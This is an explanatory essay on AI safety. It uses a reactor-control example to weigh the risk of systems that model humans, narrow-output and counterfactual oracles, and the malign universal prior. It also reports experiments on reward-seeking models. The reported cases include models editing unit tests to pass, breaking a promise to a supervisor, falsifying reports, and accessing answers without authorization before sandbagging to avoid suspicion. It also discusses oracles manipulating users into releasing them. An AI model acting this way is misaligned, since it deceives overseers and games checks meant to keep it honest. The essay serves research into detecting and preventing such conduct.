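*Thoughts on Human Models* argues that a system's understanding of people adds to the risk of manipulation, because builders make mistakes. The first very capable system will probably differ a little from its intended design, through a bug or confusion about what the design should be. If the system has a good psychological model of people, a small deviation could produce a system that uses the model to work out which loopholes its overseers will miss. Without such a model, an equally bad bug should produce a failure unrelated to human weaknesses. In the essay's toy example, a bug flips the sign of the system's goal, which would be less worrying if the goal were abstract, such as solving puzzles, than if it were closely tied to what people want.

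One critic of the essay called this magical thinking. A police department might fit a simple statistical formula to its old case files to predict which crimes its detectives will solve. The formula would contain information very useful to a criminal, but nobody would cancel the project because it seemed a short step from a program that plans the perfect crime.

The objection seems right about the formula, which cannot choose actions. A reader model is equally harmless if it only flags confusing reports for a human editor, but it becomes dangerous when someone uses a search to maximize its output. So how close modeling people is to manipulating them depends on what else the system contains. The two are closer in a language model, because the same network stores the knowledge of people and chooses the words.

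Even when a system already understands people, that knowledge alone doesn't seem to lead to much manipulation. Wen and colleagues' models started with the same knowledge of people regardless of their training target, yet false acceptance rose much less, if at all, when the target was correctness alone. But these models were weak by current standards, and nobody had reason to think they had aims of their own.

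Scott Garrabrant, who wrote the essay with Ramana Kumar, later changed the argument in a way that avoids the police example. In a 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, he explained that his worry is about which kinds of thinking overseers can tell apart. Engineers with tools for looking inside a system might learn to distinguish thinking about chemistry from thinking about people. It would be much harder to distinguish honest from manipulative thinking about people, because both involve working out what a reader knows and how the reader will take a given sentence. Engineers could then enforce a ban on all reasoning about people, but not a ban on manipulation alone.

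This is a better argument, but it also makes the drawback clearer. A system that isn't allowed to think about its readers can't work out which step of a rule will confuse them, so it can't explain the rule very well.

### What would ignorance cost?

Not understanding people could also make a system less safe, and Garrabrant and Shah spent most of their conversation weighing that danger against the danger of manipulation. Garrabrant thought it moderately likely that a very capable system would be much easier to align if it worked on something like physics without modeling people. He also saw a small but real chance that such a system would be useful enough to matter for the world as a whole. He thought those chances justified more research, since so few people were working on it.

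Shah began by arguing that a system's knowledge of people depends mostly on its task. A physics system will learn little about them whoever trains it, and a sales system can't avoid learning a lot. Garrabrant pointed to a complication. If people judge the steps of a system's reasoning as well as its results, their judgments are full of information about the judges. Shah agreed, and guessed that judging the steps might multiply a physics system's information about people by ten, while adding perhaps 1% to a sales system's. (He said that he had made up the ten.)

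For the reactor, $T_{\text{fixed}}$ evaluates only results. Engineers could also grade each step the system takes to arrive at a rule. This would probably catch some bad reasoning, but it would also teach the system what engineers find convincing.

Not grading the steps is also dangerous, because the system then has to discover how to reason through long trial and error, and it may end up reasoning in a way that nobody can follow. Garrabrant acknowledged this. He thought the risks of grading and not grading were too different to compare directly, and wanted researchers to look for ways to reduce both.

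Shah also doubted that a system's ignorance of people would keep protecting them as systems grew more capable. He mostly accepted that it protects them from a system somewhat smarter than they are, because plotting successfully against people requires a model of them. He was much more frightened of an ignorant system that was vastly smarter. If it had goals, it could use more resources, so it would study the outside world and soon know all about people, without having been trained to help them. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on an ignorant system forever. In his view, people would use it for some hard technical job and then move on.

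*Thoughts on Human Models* concedes that it isn't obvious how a system that knows nothing about people would be useful, even if it had mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing. Picking out the behavior people want from all possible behaviors takes a lot of information about what they want, and a system without it will often do the wrong thing. Shah considered the approach that relies on human feedback more than a hundred times as likely to work.

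The reactor is a favorable case for Garrabrant because engineers can specify the desired temperature and safety limits without explaining human nature. Shah himself wanted to steer AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. They eventually traced much of their disagreement to how well they thought people could oversee a system that understands people.

Whoever trained the underlying model has often already determined whether the system understands people. *Thoughts on Human Models* expects a system trained in an artificially generated virtual world to be much less likely to model people than one trained on human text and video. Mitrai's search shows that a small control problem needs neither kind of training. But designers who start with a commercial language model can't rely on the system being ignorant of people, though they can still control how much it is able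 to say.

### How much room does a fixed medium leave?

A narrow medium limits what a system can do to its readers, whatever its motives. Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their low-bandwidth oracle for the worst case. They assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it, and that being released earns the highest possible reward. Such an oracle will give that answer if it can, so the remedy is to exclude the answer from those it is permitted to give. Designers can inspect every permitted answer, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

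The reactor's engineers could write eight rules themselves and let the system choose one. That choice would carry 3 bits, while a 12-symbol rule carries up to 72. Suppose that one string in a million is a bad rule that engineers would find convincing. A set of eight random strings would include such a rule about once in 125,000 tries. A system free to write any of the $2^{72}$ possible strings would have about $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ bad ones to choose from, if it could find them, so any real protection has to come from the vocabulary's subject matter.

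That protection has some value because the list of 64 technical primitives has no words for pleading, threats or bribes. With only a bare rule, a system can persuade engineers of little except that the rule is good, but persuading them to run a bad rule may be enough to damage the plant. A motivated system could also exploit the primitives' connotations, for example by choosing "relief" over a blunter primitive of the same length.

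Commentary in ordinary English removes the limit. If the system can choose from 4,096 words, each word carries up to 12 bits, so a 200-word note can carry up to 2,400 bits on any subject. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes one way a system could use that freedom. An oracle built to give the answer most likely to come true may find a phrasing that makes its answer come true. But someone who asks about future dangers wants a warning that leads people to prevent them.

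A narrow medium also carries more information with repeated use. A system that picks one of eight rules every month has sent 72 bits after two years, as much as a single 12-symbol rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore insist that the oracle's reward depend only on its next answer, so that it gains nothing by spreading a dangerous message over several safe-looking answers.

They raise the same problem for several oracles used at once. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when people read the whole. Designers can avoid this only by asking questions that break into parts they can check separately. Engineers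 can't simulate half of a reactor rule, so they couldn't get a long rule safely this way.

The design's main drawback is that it can't produce new ideas, since the engineers must have thought of all eight rules already. They could have another program fill the list, but then the list is only as trustworthy as that program. The design also works badly when naming an answer makes it come true. Some answers are also hard to score, such as which of several research projects will succeed. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project, then rewarding the oracle for the difference between them. They allow the comparison to be entirely subjective, which puts human opinion back into the target, although an oracle with eight possible answers can't do much to exploit it.

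Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, has the opposite strengths. Its reward gives it no incentive to sway readers, so it can answer at length, but this doesn't protect readers if it has a motive unconnected to its reward. The answers people do read can also be inaccurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever the public saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's errors fell to zero for hidden predictions, but not for published ones.

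### Could a short program contain someone with a motive?

Length penalties may have a stranger weakness that doesn't depend on human text. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of the shortest programs that predict a set of data may simulate whole worlds containing reasoning beings. Those beings might then skew the predictions to influence the people who use them.

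The argument is about the universal prior, which takes the idea of description length to its limit. It covers every program in some general-purpose language and gives a program $p$ of $L(p)$ bits a weight of $2^{-L(p)}$. The probability of a sequence $x$ is then the total weight of the programs that print it:

$$P(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} 2^{-L(p)}$$

To predict what comes next, a user of the prior keeps the programs that have matched the data so far and takes a weighted average of their predictions. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another gets about 1,000 times the weight, regardless of how long either takes to run.

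In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (the Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior), Mark Xu estimates how short a program containing reasoners could be. He uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. The rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for which cell to read as output might fit in 16 bytes, though he gives a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. If such a world runs for long enough, it may produce beings with goals. They might realize that a world as simple as theirs has a lot of weight in somebody else's predictions, and take control of the output cell. They would keep that weight by predicting well, then change a prediction to serve their own goals when an important decision depended on it.

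Their program could outweigh an honest one because it may need fewer bits to pick out the source of the data. Suppose the data come from a camera. An honest program has to specify our universe and then the camera's location, which takes a lot of bits. The reasoners can ignore most cameras and imitate only those whose data affect important decisions. If one data stream in $10^{15}$ is important, this saves about 50 bits.

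The argument works only if a lot is true at once. Using more computation has to carry no penalty. At least one simple world has to produce beings who want to influence other worlds and can control the output. And someone has to make important decisions using the universal prior or something very like it.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* disputes the last of these. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who is using it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but a practical method has to favor programs that finish quickly, and a program that simulates a universe before making its first prediction is about as slow as a program can be. One reply is that the beings don't need an exact simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without building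 a copy of it. The post answers that small departures from an ideal case sometimes have large effects. For example, the very thin layer of air next to a wing's surface greatly affects the forces on the wing.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* raises a different objection. The instructions that write a program's output leave no trace inside the simulated world, so its inhabitants have no evidence about which part of their world somebody is reading. Even a small machine might have 80 output instructions with three possibilities each, or $3^{80}$ combinations. Christiano replies that the inhabitants can write their message in many places at once, choosing places that a short instruction could specify. Reading the data from one particular old camera would take a far longer instruction. He also thinks the attempt would take few resources. If a civilization had only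 a 1% probability of making it, that would add about 7 bits to the length of the civilization's description.

None of this applies to the reactor's vocabulary. A 12-symbol rule takes 9 bytes, just below the bottom of Xu's range, which assumes a language that can repeat an instruction. The 64 primitives can't express a loop, so no rule written in them can simulate a world. The argument would matter only if designers let the system write long programs and put no limit on their running time.

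But $T_{\text{fixed}}$ penalizes the length of the report, not the size of the system that writes it. That system may be a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, which is large enough to contain a motive. According to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano makes roughly the same argument about neural networks. Researchers can test whether training gives networks aims that their targets don't describe, and the results so far are more useful to the reactor's designers than anything about the Game of Life.

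### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested for one such aim, which they call reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents whatever scores it and adjusts its behavior to what it believes will score well. This is hard to detect from ordinary behavior because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to score well and one that aims to do the job will act alike.

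So the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that an automated code grader prefers one way of building a list in Python, while users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Then both copies wrote code. If each copy followed the preference its documents attributed to the grader, the model was putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'. The documents had to make the two preferences conflict because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

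The method mostly worked on models whose aims the researchers had planted. They then applied it to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behavior changed comparatively little in documents where two other parties were in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

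In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it couldn't complete its programming task without that tool. This time the documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
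|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late model was honest depended largely on whether it believed honesty would score well. It behaved similarly in a task where it could falsify reports for a regulator.

The most direct evidence on fixed targets comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded only solutions that passed unit tests, and both models learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model used a coding style when it believed the grader liked that style than when it believed the grader disliked it. For one model, this difference rose from 33 percentage points before the model learned to cheat to 86 afterwards. For the other, it rose only from 2 to 15.

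Unit tests don't check coding style or include a model of a reader. Yet training on them made the models more willing to satisfy a grader that had preferences. Training on a fixed check can apparently teach a system more than how to pass that check, and it may teach the system to find out what the grader prefers.

If the grader is only a reactor simulation, a system with this aim has no obvious reason to manipulate engineers. It would do better to look for errors in the simulation or tamper with it, as Redwood's models tampered with their tests. The system has a reason to manipulate people when they stand between it and its score. In the promise experiment, the model deceived its supervisor because the supervisor was in the way of finishing the task. Engineers who read drafts and order extra simulations when a draft worries them are in the same position.

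The system could also come to treat the engineers as graders. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a grader, and a team that accepts or rejects reports isn't very different. A system trained only on simulations could then seek the engineers' approval the first time they review its work. Nobody has tested that step, and a preference for one coding style is a long way from persuading an engineer to run an unsafe rule. But in at least one case, a model gave a worse answer because of how it would look to people. Højmark and colleagues recount, from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, how a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

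The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust their method many times before it gave reliable results, so a model that shows no effect might still be reward-seeking. Redwood's models had also learned to cheat, and nobody has repeated the measurement on a model that couldn't edit its tests. If cheating taught them to attend to the grader, a model trained in a sealed simulator would pick up much less of that habit.

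The reactor's designers could run the same kind of test on their own system. They would train one copy on documents in which the engineers prefer rules with familiar-looking formulas and the simulator's operators prefer unfamiliar ones, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies would then write rules under $T_{\text{fixed}}$, which has no term for familiarity. If each copy's formulas matched the taste its documents attributed to the engineers, the system would be using its free choices to please its readers, although its target had never rewarded this.
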